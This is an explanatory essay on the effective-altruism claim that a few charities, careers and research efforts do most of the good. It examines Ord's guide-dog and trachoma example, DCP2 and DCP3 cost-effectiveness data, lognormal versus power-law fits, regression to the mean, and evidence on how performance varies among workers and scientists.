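# Heavy-tailed impact: the claim that a few charities, careers and projects do most of the good, and its role in AI safety funding

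## What the claim says and where it came from

Heavy-tailed impact is the claim that a small share of charities, careers and projects does most of the good. It is a central idea of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. The idea became influential in global health, and effective altruists later applied it to careers, research and work on the safety of artificial intelligence. Its best-known source is Toby Ord's *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), a short essay from the Center for Global Development, a research institute. Ord is an Oxford philosopher and the founder of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more, and more effectively. *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists the essay among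 the papers that started the movement.

Ord opens with a donor who has $40,000 to spend on blindness. The money can train one guide dog and its new owner in the United States. It can also pay for surgeries in Africa, at less than $20 per patient, to treat trachoma, an infection that turns the eyelashes inward until they scar the eye. Ord estimates that the donor can help one blind person or cure more than 2,000, and that choosing the guide dog wastes about 99.95 percent of the good the money could have done.

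The example contains a medical mistake. Trachoma surgery can prevent blindness but cannot reverse it. The charity evaluator GiveWell had made this point four years earlier, in *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* (2009). It assumed that each operation cost $20 to $60 and that the condition would recur in half of all cases. Preventing one case of blindness then costs $80 to $240 if half the patients would otherwise go blind, and well over $1,000 if only 5 percent would. GiveWell had no data to choose between these rates. Ord's $40,000 would prevent 170 to 500 cases at the 50 percent rate and fewer than 40 at the 5 percent rate, which still puts the surgery far ahead of the dog.

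The philosopher Peter Singer repeated the comparison in a TED talk. He later conceded, in the discussion under *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), that he should have spoken of preventing blindness. According to *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (2023), effective altruists have mostly dropped the example, which leaves anyone it persuades without a well-evaluated charity to give to.

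Ord calls the example unrealistic. Few health budgets can be spent in either a rich country or a poor one, and most choices are between different kinds of benefit. To compare those, health economists use the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to early death, or the equivalent lost to illness or disability. If a condition makes someone deaf for ten years, each counted as a third of a year lost, and then kills them five years early, it causes (10 × 0.333) + 5 = 8.33 DALYs. A programme's cost-effectiveness is the number of DALYs it averts per $1,000 spent.

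Ord took real figures from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), known as DCP2, which compiles cost-effectiveness estimates for health programmes in poorer countries. It covers five ways of fighting HIV and AIDS. By its estimates, antiretroviral drugs were 50 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that marks the onset of AIDS. Preventing transmission from mother to child was five times as cost-effective as the drugs, condom distribution about twice as cost-effective as that, and education for high-risk groups about twice as cost-effective again. Overall, education was about 1,400 times as cost-effective as the surgery.

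Across all 108 programmes in DCP2, the estimates ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best programme did about 15,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst and 60 times as much as the median one. If a funder spread money equally across all of them, the top 20 percent of programmes would produce 80 percent of the benefit.

### The moral argument

Ord concludes from these figures that funders have a duty to find the best programmes and pay for them. He starts from a fixed budget and the premise that people matter equally, so that a larger health benefit is better than a smaller one. Experts disagree about how bad one disability is compared with another, whether to discount future years, and whether a year of life counts the same at every age. Ord estimates that reasonable choices on these points change a condition's DALY count only slightly in some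 cases and at most double or halve it in others. He argues that most of these disputes therefore hardly affect the ranking of programmes, because programmes often differ by a factor of a hundred.

Ord treats competing moral considerations the same way. Treating a million people in a fairly rich city may be less fair than treating a million spread between the city and the poorer countryside, but he doesn't think the unfairness removes 99 percent of the value. Some people object that consequences are not all that matters. Ord answers that every plausible ethical theory gives them weight, especially when lives are at stake, and that a funder violates nobody's rights by picking a better health programme. Others dislike weighing money against life. Ord replies that the budget is already fixed, so the choice is between using it to save a thousand lives and using it to save ten thousand.

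He concludes that funders should actively search the whole range of programmes open to them and move most of their money to the very best. Doing so is worth almost as much as raising new money. A funder who shifts a grant from a programme that saves 1,000 lives to one that saves 10,000 at the same cost saves 9,000 more lives.

Someone who denies that benefits to different people add up will reject this argument at the start. For everyone else, the harder problem is that an estimate can be wrong about what a programme achieves. Ord's factor of two covers disagreement about how to value health, but not this kind of error. The trachoma estimate contained such an error, and correcting it raised the cost at least fourfold and possibly more than fiftyfold.

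Ord allows for error with a rough check. If the best programme is only a tenth as good as DCP2 indicates and the worst is ten times better, the range runs from 0.2 to 30 DALYs per $1,000, and the best is still 150 times as effective as the worst. A tenfold cut was not excessive, given that GiveWell found major errors in DCP2 in 2011.

### Heavy tails, lognormals and power laws

A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough that a few cases make up a large share of the total. (Some stricter statistical definitions exclude the lognormal described below.) City size is heavy-tailed, but human height is not. Newman points out in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town, whereas the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. In a talk to effective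 altruists, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained why small samples can mislead when a distribution is heavy-tailed. Measuring five random people gives a decent estimate of average height, but digging in five random places gives a bad estimate of how much gold the ground holds, because most of it lies in a few seams.

Sums of many small influences tend to produce a bell curve. Good done per dollar behaves more like a product:

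people reached × chance of success × benefit to each person ÷ cost

Suppose a programme can be three times better or three times worse than the typical one on each of these four factors. One that is better on all four is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as cost-effective as the typical one. If the factors were added instead, it would be three times as cost-effective. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so when many independent factors multiply, the logarithm of the result tends toward a bell curve. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a lognormal distribution.

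This is a reason to expect a heavy tail, but not evidence of one. Four factors are not many, and they may move together. If programmes that help people more also cost more, for example, the spread narrows. A lognormal also cannot represent programmes that do nothing or do harm. In *The best solutions are far more effective than others*, 80,000 Hours also argues that charities which do more good do not reliably attract more money, so no market-like pressure removes large differences.

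If cost-effectiveness follows a lognormal distribution and its base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.7, about two-thirds of programmes lie within a factor of five of the median. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation is 0.7 × 2.303 = 1.61. The top 20 percent of a bell curve begins 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20 percent of programmes hold about 78 percent of the total, which is the area under a standard bell curve below 1.61 − 0.84 = 0.77. By the same method, the top 2.5 percent average about 15 times the mean and 53 times the median. In a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as on most IQ tests, the top 2.5 percent average only about 1.35 times the mean.

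A standard deviation of 0.7 is realistic for health programmes. 80,000 Hours calculated 0.96 for DCP2 and 0.73 for the third edition, DCP3 (2017). But DCP2 is only roughly lognormal. A true lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.96 would put 91 percent of the total in the top fifth, whereas Ord found 80 percent in DCP2.

A power law, or Pareto distribution, has a heavier far tail than a lognormal. The share of cases above a value x falls as x to the power of minus alpha, and a lower alpha means a heavier tail. (Newman's exponent is higher by one because it describes the density of cases at x rather than the share above it.) With an alpha of 1.16, the top 20 percent hold 80 percent of the total, almost the same as in the lognormal example, but the very largest cases hold more of the total under the power law.

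| Share of the total held by | Bell curve (mean 100, s.d. 15) | Lognormal (log10 s.d. 0.7) | Power law (alpha 1.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 percent | 24% | 78% | 80% |
| Top 1 percent | 1.4% | 24% | 53% |
| Top 0.1 percent | 0.15% | 7% | 38% |

This difference is large. Under the power law, a funder who misses the best option in every thousand forgoes more than a third of all the good available. If alpha is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, and the average of any real sample depends mostly on its largest case.

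A list of about a hundred programmes cannot establish that impact follows a power law, as effective altruists often say it does. A lognormal distribution's tail eventually falls faster than any power law's, but *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) explains that over a limited range it resembles a power law with a slowly rising exponent. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, conclude that researchers can rarely, if ever, be certain that a quantity follows a power law. When a power law does fit, it usually fits only above some minimum value.

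### Better than what?

The best programme in DCP2 is 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 60 times as cost-effective as the median, but only 13 times as cost-effective as the mean, which is 23 DALYs averted per $1,000.

The ratio of the best programme to the worst is the least useful, because a single nearly useless programme can make it arbitrarily large. In DCP2 the median programme is 250 times as effective as the worst, so much of the 15,000-fold ratio reflects how bad the worst programme is.

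The median is the right baseline for a donor who is known to support something typical. If nothing is known about the donor's choice, 80,000 Hours argues that it is more accurate to treat it as random, and a random choice yields the mean on average. For example, if nine of ten programmes do 1 unit of good per dollar and the tenth does 91, the best is 91 times as good as the median. But a donor who picks at random can expect 10 units per dollar, so knowing which programme is best would improve the result only about ninefold. The mean is far above the median when the distribution is heavy-tailed. In the lognormal example it is 3.7 times the median, and nearly four in five programmes fall below the mean.

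Even the mean may be too low a baseline. A donor who uses common sense to rule out the bottom half, then picks at random from the rest, can expect nearly twice the mean. The DCP2 average also counts each programme once, however much money it receives, so it may differ from what the average dollar achieves. The baselines are also easy to mix up. In its popular article, 80,000 Hours puts the best DCP2 programmes at 23 times the mean, but 23 is the mean itself, and the ratio for the top 2.5 percent is 11.

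Ord's check is much less reassuring against these baselines. If the estimate for the best programme is cut to 30 DALYs per $1,000, that programme is six times as good as the median but only 1.3 times as good as the mean. However, the mean would also fall if other high estimates proved inflated.

Cotton-Barratt says that in a sufficiently extreme distribution, a donor should be disappointed to learn that an option is at the 90th percentile, because most of the hoped-for value was at the 99th. In a lognormal distribution, the 90th percentile falls below the mean only when the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm exceeds about 1.1, a wider spread than DCP2's. At 0.7, an option at the 90th percentile is about twice as good as the mean, so the donor should be pleased.

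### After-the-fact and predictable spread

All these ratios describe options that somebody has already measured, but donors and job-seekers have to choose beforehand. 80,000 Hours illustrates the difference with a lottery in which a thousand people buy tickets and one wins. Although the payoffs turn out to be extremely unequal, every ticket had the same expected value beforehand, so choosing carefully would not have helped.

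After-the-fact spread is how much the options' measured results differ, including any differences caused by measurement error. Predictable spread is how much their expected values differ, given what the chooser can know in advance. Predictable spread therefore depends partly on the chooser. For example, a funder who has read a good trial can tell apart two programmes that look alike to a newcomer.

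Most real choices fall between a lottery and full foresight. In the lognormal example, suppose that foreseeable differences and luck multiply together independently, so that their variances add on the logarithmic scale. If donors can foresee all of the variance, the top 2.5 percent average 15 times the mean, as before. If they can foresee half of it, the 2.5 percent that look best in advance average about 8 times the mean. If they can foresee a quarter, the figure is 5, and if they can foresee none, the apparent best are no better than a random pick. These fractions are illustrative assumptions, but they indicate how far short of the headline ratio donors can fall even when the outcomes are measured correctly.

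Ord's most striking success story, the eradication of smallpox, is also judged in hindsight. By his figures it cost about $1.5 billion in 2013 money and had saved more than 100 million lives, at less than $15 each, which makes it more cost-effective than anything in DCP2. 80,000 Hours points out that eradication might have failed, so its expected cost-effectiveness was lower when governments were deciding whether to pay for it. Similarly, Ord's duty to seek out the best programmes applies only as far as funders can recognise them in time. Funders of bed nets or vaccines can look up how earlier programmes of the same kind turned out, but the governments considering smallpox eradication had no successful precedent because no human disease had been eradicated before.

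## Evidence from cost-effectiveness data

Ord's figures came from one report on one field. To check whether the pattern holds elsewhere, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gathered every comparable dataset he could find. He took several from Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, published under the funder's former name, Open Philanthropy. These include DCP3 and WHO-CHOICE, the World Health Organization's review of health programmes. They also include about 200 public health measures assessed by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and about 370 American social policies from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy. Todd added 41 education programmes in poorer countries and about 20 ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

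| Dataset and unit | Median | Mean | Top 2.5% | Top 2.5% ÷ mean | Top 2.5% ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCP2 (DALYs per $1,000) | 5 | 23 | 250 | 11 | 52 |
| DCP3 (DALYs per $1,000) | 4 | 17 | 170 | 10 | 38 |
| WHO-CHOICE, average cost (DALYs per 1,000 international dollars) | 12 | 29 | 310 | 11 | 25 |
| WHO-CHOICE, incremental cost (same unit) | 7 | 41 | 670 | 16 | 93 |
| NICE (healthy years per £1,000) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 15 | 120 |
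| Washington State (benefit ÷ cost) | 5 | 22 | 360 | 16 | 68 |
| Education, poorer countries (adjusted school years per $100) | 0.64 | 7.1 | 140 | 20 | 220 |
| Climate (tonnes of CO2 avoided per $1,000) | 10 | 23 | 180 | 8 | 18 |

The ratios to the median rest on unrounded medians, and the Washington row leaves out about 70 policies that did more harm than good.

The top 2.5 percent of options in each dataset average 8 to 20 times the mean and roughly 20 to 200 times the median. Both ends of these ranges come from the education and climate datasets, which are so small that their top 2.5 percent is a single option. Without them, the ranges narrow to 10 to 16 times the mean and 25 to 120 times the median. Even in DCP2, the top 2.5 percent is only about three programmes, so one bad estimate can greatly change their average.

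The spread is smaller when the options are more alike. Among Washington's criminal justice policies, the top 2.5 percent are only 3 times as good as the mean. In a toolkit of British school programmes from the Education Endowment Foundation, the ratio is just over 2. Better measurement may partly explain the smaller spread, because the British toolkit relies mostly on meta-analyses, which pool many studies and are therefore less noisy than single estimates. If so, some of the spread in the other datasets is noise.

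### The AidGrade dispute

In 2015, AidGrade data seemed to contradict the heavy-tailed pattern. The economist Eva Vivalt, who founded AidGrade, explains in *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us* that the non-profit collects the results of academic studies of development programmes. At a conference of effective altruists, she showed that the programmes' estimated effects roughly followed a bell curve. The economist Robin Hanson, who also spoke there, heard another speaker say that effectiveness looked more like a power law. In *Youth Movements* (2015), Hanson contrasted the two talks and remarked that youth movements have long motivated their members with exaggerated claims.

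Jeff Kaufman replied in *Effectiveness* (2015) that Vivalt had measured something other than cost-effectiveness. AidGrade's effect sizes are in standard deviations of whatever outcome a study tracked. If improved stoves reduce chest pain by 0.51 standard deviations, they score 0.51, whatever they cost and however much chest pain matters. On this scale, curing a fifth of colds counts the same as curing a fifth of cancers. The size of the intervention is also arbitrary, since one study might pay families $10 to send a child to school and another $100.

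Differences in cost alone can create a large spread in cost-effectiveness. Open Philanthropy put the cost per person at about $5 for a bed net, $0.33 to $1 for deworming and $250 for a cash transfer, so two programmes with equal effect sizes could differ several hundredfold in impact per dollar. Todd found that dividing benefits by cost widened the spread in both DCP2 and the British school toolkit, whereas it would have narrowed the spread if costs rose in step with benefits.

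Kaufman also compared DCP2 with simulated data. A bell curve with DCP2's mean of 21.5 and standard deviation of 47.7 would put about a third of programmes below zero, but DCP2 has none. A lognormal fitted much better. Hanson then added a note to his post accepting, "for now", that Vivalt's results concerned different ways of achieving the same effect and did not address variation between different kinds of aim.

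However, Vivalt's data rarely show a clear difference between the effects of two programmes that pursue the same outcome, so a donor who has already chosen an outcome may gain little from further comparison. Vivalt also found that a typical study's result differs by almost 100 percent from the average of similar earlier studies. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020), she found that programmes run by governments have smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for sample size. A donor who expects a government to expand a successful pilot should therefore expect the expanded programme to have a smaller effect than the pilot did.

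### Deworming and bed nets

DCP2 put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY. In 2011, after months of correspondence with six scholars, GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind this figure. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* reports five errors in it. Correcting all five raises the estimate to $326.43 per DALY.

Nearly all the supposed benefit came from one symptom, a lasting cognitive impairment that roundworm causes in some children. The spreadsheet's creator mistook the number of children at risk for the number affected, which overstated the number of cases twentyfold. The creator also applied a count per million children to a group of only 208,530, which overstated it another fivefold. A published table of disability weights had two entries swapped, so a loss of 5 to 10 IQ points counted as nearly half as bad as death (0.463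 instead of 0.024). The other two errors concerned the severity and duration of whipworm symptoms. Because the errors multiplied, fixing only the swapped weight raised the cost to just $23.92, according to GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*.

A simple check would have exposed the problem, because the figures implied that this one symptom caused 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American children, while the official total for roundworm in that group was 31,000. The chapter had 18 authors, but the mistake went uncorrected through five years of citations. GiveWell's explanation is that outsiders cannot judge a cost per DALY without examining the whole calculation, and that in aid a wrong figure may never produce a visibly strange result.

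The erroneous estimate for deworming, $3.41 per DALY, equals 293 DALYs averted per $1,000, just under Ord's maximum of 300. GiveWell notes that DCP2 ranked deworming second, behind hygiene promotion. If a funder split money equally among all the programmes, deworming would account for about 12 percent of the estimated benefit at that figure. The corrected estimate is 3 DALYs per $1,000, which is below the DCP2 median. GiveWell thought the correction too harsh, partly because DCP2 ignored long-term effects, and put its own best estimate at $30 to $80 per DALY, or roughly 12 to 33 DALYs per $1,000. GiveWell could not examine any other DCP2 estimate in the same depth, so this case doesn't establish how common such errors are.

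The estimate for bed nets also fell a long way, with no known error of this kind. DCP2 ranked insecticide-treated nets eighth, at 90 DALYs per $1,000. In 2022 GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a life for just under $5,000 in some countries. If saving a life averts 30 DALYs, as analysts often assume, that is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, a fifteenth of the DCP2 figure. Todd attributes most of the fall to inaccuracy in the original estimate, and some to other funders having taken the best opportunities.

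GiveWell estimates a similar figure for its most recent large grant, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has one of the highest rates of child death from malaria. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant should avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 per death averted, or 7 DALYs averted per $1,000. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with 25th and 75th percentile estimates of 5.4 and 20.8 times.

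This estimate has much better evidence behind it than a single spreadsheet. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a study that compared nearby households on opposite sides of provincial borders, where one side had recently received nets and the other had not. The study found that net campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths.

DCP2 therefore identified good programmes more reliably than it estimated their cost-effectiveness. GiveWell still recommends nets. In 2022 it rated deworming about as cost-effective as nets, though mainly because of a small chance that treatment greatly raises children's later incomes.

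### Regression to the mean

Top estimates tend to fall when researchers revisit them, even if nobody made a blunder. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because an option usually reaches the top of a list partly by being very good and partly because error inflated its estimate.

For quantities that multiply, the size of the fall is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale:

log(measured value) = log(true value) + log(error)

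Suppose that true values and errors are independent and both lognormal. The best guess then shrinks the measured distance from the median, on the log scale, by this factor:

variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the two variances are equal, the factor is one half, and halving a number's logarithm amounts to taking the number's square root. The best guess for an option measured at 50 times the median is then √50, or about 7, times the median. It rises to about 19 times if errors make up a quarter of the total variance, and falls to less than 3 times if they make up three-quarters.

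The figure of 7 is the midpoint of the plausible true values. Their average is higher because they also follow a lognormal distribution. With DCP2's spread and equal variances, an option measured at 50 times the median would be worth, on average, 13 times the median. That is about 4 times the mean, compared with 11 times before any correction.

Nobody knows how much of the variance in the estimates comes from error. Open Philanthropy assumed that it was at most half, and called this "a non-trivial assumption". If error is half the variance, the model would predict about 38 DALYs per $1,000 for deworming, slightly above GiveWell's range of 12 to 33. For bed nets it would predict about 21, roughly three times GiveWell's recent figures. GiveWell's lower figures could mean that the errors were larger than assumed, that they were biased towards optimism, or that the best opportunities had gone.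 Regression can also change the order of a list, since it lowers the least reliable estimates most.

Errors with heavier tails can do more damage. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa analysed this in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), while studying how AI systems might exploit flawed measures of success. In their model, an estimate is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential, choosing options with ever higher estimates keeps yielding higher true values. If the error's tail is heavier than an exponential, and sufficiently heavier than the tail of the true values, the expected true value eventually falls back to the overall average, because extreme estimates then almost always result from extreme errors.

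Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates multiply, so the result applies to their logarithms. Complete failure is therefore unlikely, because it would require errors with a tail heavier than any power law on the ordinary scale. A milder problem is more plausible. If true values are lognormal and errors follow a power law, the best guess of an option's true value stops rising once its estimate passes a certain point, and an even higher estimate is no reason to prefer it. Misplaced decimal points could produce such errors. DCP2 printed its estimate for schistosomiasis, another worm disease, as $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY instead of $336 to $692.

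Several readers objected that real errors are rarely independent of true values. Thomas and Kwa give an example in which dependence makes the problem worse. If estimates are noisy for middling options and exact for all others, almost all of the most extreme estimates will be for middling options. Charity data could have this flaw if researchers study outstanding programmes carefully and ordinary ones badly.

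### Power law or lognormal?

Estimation error also affects attempts to identify the shape of the distribution. Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, fitted a power law to the 93 programmes in DCP3 and obtained an alpha of 1.11. He then ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far the data are from a fitted curve; a low p-value counts against the curve. The test did not reject the power law (p = 0.79) or a lognormal (p = 0.96), but it did reject a bell curve (p < 0.000001). As one commenter pointed out, these results do not support the paper's title, and Dickens acknowledges in his opening lines that the distribution might be lognormal.

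The test is also weak because it assumes the curve's parameters are known in advance. Dickens estimated them from the same data he was testing, which can make the fit look better than it is. He tried a newer test designed to avoid this problem, but it showed a very strong fit to a power law when he ran it on random lognormal data.

Dickens simulated estimation error by multiplying power-law data by lognormal noise, which made the tail look heavier than it was. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, which he describes as an error of about 50 percent, the true alpha behind DCP3 is about 1.15. If the standard deviation is 1, or an error of 100 percent, alpha is about 1.8. The larger error would account for only about a third of DCP3's total variance, well within the limit that Open Philanthropy assumed. In simulated lists of only 93 programmes, data with this much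 error usually still passed the test.

The difference matters a great deal to a funder because it changes how much of the good the best options do. In a pure power law, the top fraction *p* of options holds *p* to the power of (1 − 1/alpha) of the total. The top 1 percent would hold about 63 percent of the good at an alpha of 1.11, and 13 percent at 1.8. A lognormal with DCP3's measured spread gives 26 percent. The 63 percent figure is an extrapolation. In DCP3 itself, the top 2.5 percent hold only about a quarter of the total, so most of the good implied by such a power law would come from programmes better than any on the list.

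### How much a donor can gain

After weighing these problems, Todd guesses that the top 2.5 percent of measurable options in an area are actually 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, and more likely near the lower end. The equal-variance calculation above gives about 4 times, which is consistent with this. Todd also points out a problem besides regression to the mean: other funders often fund the best options first. For example, vaccinating children was among the most cost-effective programmes in the data, but the Gates Foundation and aid agencies already pay for almost all of it.

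There is also a mathematical limit to how much a donor can gain by choosing well. If a donor can only identify the top 10 percent of options, those options can average at most 10 times the mean, even if all the others achieve nothing. A hundredfold gain would require identifying the top 1 percent.

There are also reasons to think the data understate the spread. Researchers seldom run trials of programmes that look hopeless, so the datasets mostly compare plausible options. The datasets also average over places. The death rate from malaria in Burkina Faso is about five times that in Kenya and 50 times that in India, and the value of a bednet varies accordingly. Organisations also differ in how well they run the same programme, although Todd thinks the difference is only about twofold among competent ones.

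The largest omission is work that trials cannot measure, such as research and lobbying. Todd notes that many of philanthropy's greatest successes were of this kind, and guesses that including it would widen the spread by a further factor of 2 to 10. The best options would then be about 10 times as good as the mean, and perhaps 100 times. He says this step rests on his impression of rough estimates, because by definition there are no data on such work.

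Experts in global poverty give a figure at the top of that range. In a 2020 survey, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 45 of them how many times more cost-effective the best charity helping the world's poorest people is than an average one. The median answer was 100, while members of the public typically answered about 2. Some studies that compare charities across countries report an even larger gap. Happier Lives Institute's *The best charities to donate to* (2025) puts the average of its top five charities at about 1,000 times a typical charity in a rich country.

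Todd suggests several reasons why the experts' figure is higher than his. They were judging the single best charity rather than the top 2.5 percent, they may have taken "average" to mean the median, and they may have been thinking of past results rather than what a donor could predict. He adds that it would be reasonable to prefer their estimate, since they specialize in global health and he does not. If they did mean the median, the two estimates are closer than they look, because a charity 100 times as good as the median would be only about 22 times as good as the mean by DCP2's figures.

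## Evidence from careers and research

Effective altruists similarly claim that a few workers in a field produce most of its results, so choosing the right career or hiring the right person matters enormously. In 2021, Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd reviewed the research on this in *How much does performance differ between people?* They call their review shallow and define performance very loosely. It can mean one day's sales or a lifetime of citations, and can include results outside the worker's control.

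They compare fields by the top 1 percent's share of the total. If everyone performed equally, that share would be 1 percent.

| What is counted | Among whom | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity | Companies funded by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | Authors with at least six weeks on it | 46% |
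| Income | Everyone in the world, 2005 | 21% |
| Citations | Scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers written | Scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Output | Applicants for jobs such as cook | 3.7% |
| Output | Applicants for jobs such as mail carrier | 3.0% |

The figure for scientists' papers is almost the same as the one for cooks, although the first comes from a lognormal distribution and the second from a bell curve. Knowing that a field is heavy-tailed is therefore of little use to a job-seeker who doesn't know how heavy the tail is.

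The bestseller figure varies widely with the software used to estimate it. One package estimated an alpha of 1.20, which implies that the top 1 percent hold 46 percent of the total. Another estimated 1.08 from the same data, which implies 71 percent. Daniel and Todd suggest that the packages disagreed because one fitted the power law from five weeks on the list and the other from six.

### What an employer could predict

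These figures all describe how much results differed after the fact. The evidence on differences that can be predicted in advance is much weaker, and Daniel and Todd say their review made them slightly less confident that very heavy tails are widespread in predictable differences. They still guess that such tails are common in complex work like research or leadership, but they base this more on general impressions than on the studies they read.

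One difficulty is that a trait can predict performance without predicting who will be an outlier. Suppose that performance is intelligence multiplied by luck, that the two are independent, and that an employer can measure only intelligence. Then:

expected performance = intelligence × average luck

Lognormal luck would give performance a heavy tail even if intelligence, and therefore expected performance, followed a bell curve. On the IQ scale, the top 2.5 percent of applicants would then be expected to perform only about a third better than average, however extreme the eventual results.

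A recent meta-analysis that Daniel and Todd cite suggests that the effects of traits such as intelligence and personality add together in ordinary jobs. If the effects of many measurable traits multiplied instead, predicted performance would have a heavy tail. Psychologists also disagree about how well intelligence predicts performance. Two meta-analyses of broadly the same data estimated the correlation at 0.51 and 0.22. The estimates differ because the analyses corrected for measurement problems differently.

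There is better evidence of predictability in mathematics. Among contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, each extra point is associated with 4.5 percent more citations later. If that rate holds across all 42 points, a contestant with a perfect score can expect about six times as many citations as one who scores zero. Inventions are also partly predictable. A Canadian programme rated inventions before they reached the market, and 55 percent of those with its top rating succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with its lowest. But this result measures only whether an invention succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the programme could identify the few very large successes.

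### The dispute over the bell curve

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged organisational psychologists' long-held assumption that job performance follows a bell curve. They used 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and fitted both a bell curve and a power law to each sample. The power law was closer to the data in all 54 academic fields they examined. They left out supervisors' ratings because employers often tell supervisors to grade on a bell curve.

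As with the DCP3 data, fitting a power law better than a bell curve does not show that the data follow a power law. The results also depend on which people and measures were chosen. More than three-quarters of the people were researchers, all of whom had published in one of the top five journals in their field during a nine-and-a-half-year period. The sample therefore excluded researchers who had tried and failed to do so.

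Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the extreme skew may come from the measures used. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before anyone can infer the distribution of job performance from it, including that it reflect behaviour and combine many behaviours. The count of Oscar nominations that O'Boyle and Aguinis used for actors depends heavily on other people's votes. Marritt writes in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* that the critics' key demonstration concerned samples drawn only from the upper tail of a bell curve.

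Such sampling produces only limited skew. If a sample contains only the upper half of a bell curve and performance is measured from the midpoint, the top 1 percent account for 3.6 percent of total performance. Starting the sample further up the curve, and measuring from there, raises this share towards a limit of 5.6 percent. Daniel and Todd calculate a share of 14 percent for papers in the journal *Nature*, among scientists with at least the equivalent of one paper of their own. Selection from a bell curve cannot explain that share unless publication also magnifies differences in performance.

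The choice of measure can matter more. Beck and colleagues found that points per minute on court have a thin tail among professional basketball players. Career point totals are much more skewed, but they also depend on how long players last and how many minutes their coaches give them.

Joo, Aguinis and Bradley ran a more demanding test in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), comparing seven distributions on 229 samples. They first discarded any distribution that fitted significantly worse than another. If one of the remaining distributions was a special case of another, they kept the simpler one. If several still remained, they discarded those flexible enough to take many shapes. They concluded that 75 percent of the samples most likely had an exponential tail, which eventually falls faster than a power law's. Many of the samples of bank tellers and other routine workers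 fitted a bell curve.

This result counts against the claim that power laws are everywhere, but the 75 percent depends heavily on the last rule. Before the researchers applied it, 58 percent of the samples were undetermined and only 32 percent had an exponential tail. In agricultural research, for example, they could not tell from the data whether the distribution was a lognormal or a power law with an exponential cutoff, and they chose the power law with a cutoff because the lognormal is more flexible. The lognormal may therefore still fit many fields.

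Daniel and Todd give little weight to the earlier papers in this dispute. They point out that Beck and colleagues tested the bell curve only against an exponential distribution, partly because their software often failed to fit a power law.

### Luck and ability in science

Science offers the best evidence on how much of the spread is predictable. Daniel and Todd rely mainly on a study by Sinatra and colleagues (2016), who analysed physics papers published between 1893 and 2010. They kept only the 2,887 scientists who had published regularly over at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper had received ten years after publication. In their model:

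citations to a paper = Q × luck

Q is a factor that differs between scientists but stays the same throughout a career. Luck varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. A scientist's total citations therefore depend on Q, luck and the number of papers.

For a single paper, luck matters more than Q. Over a long career, good and bad luck largely average out, so Q becomes the main reason some scientists collect far more citations than others. A simpler model without differences in Q did not fit the data.

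Daniel and Todd conclude that scientific achievement is heavy-tailed even when predicted in advance, but their own figures suggest a fairly light tail. The top 1 percent of scientists have 3.1 percent of total Q, about the same as the share of output that comes from the top 1 percent of mail carriers. A scientist at the 99th percentile has a Q 2.9 times the median. Scientists also differ in how many papers they write. If a funder somehow knew both Q and the number of papers in advance, the top 1 percent of scientists would account for about 6 percent of expected citations, assuming the two are independent.

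Real funders know less than this. Estimates of Q from early papers predicted Nobel prizes better than total citations did, but an estimate based on a scientist's first six years is not available until sixteen years into the career, because each paper needs ten years to collect citations. Sinatra and colleagues also used scientists' first 20 papers to predict their h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. For about 40 percent of the most productive scientists, the prediction missed by more than two standard deviations. The model also leaves out people who quit science early, whom a funder cannot identify in advance.

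Liu and colleagues (2018), whose work Daniel and Todd also describe, later found that scientists and artists have "hot streaks", short periods in which their work is unusually successful, and that these can begin at any point in a career. A scientist's two most-cited papers therefore tend to be close together, which the constant-Q model does not predict. A funder who judges a scientist by a few early papers may be seeing a streak that is about to end, or judging before one has begun.

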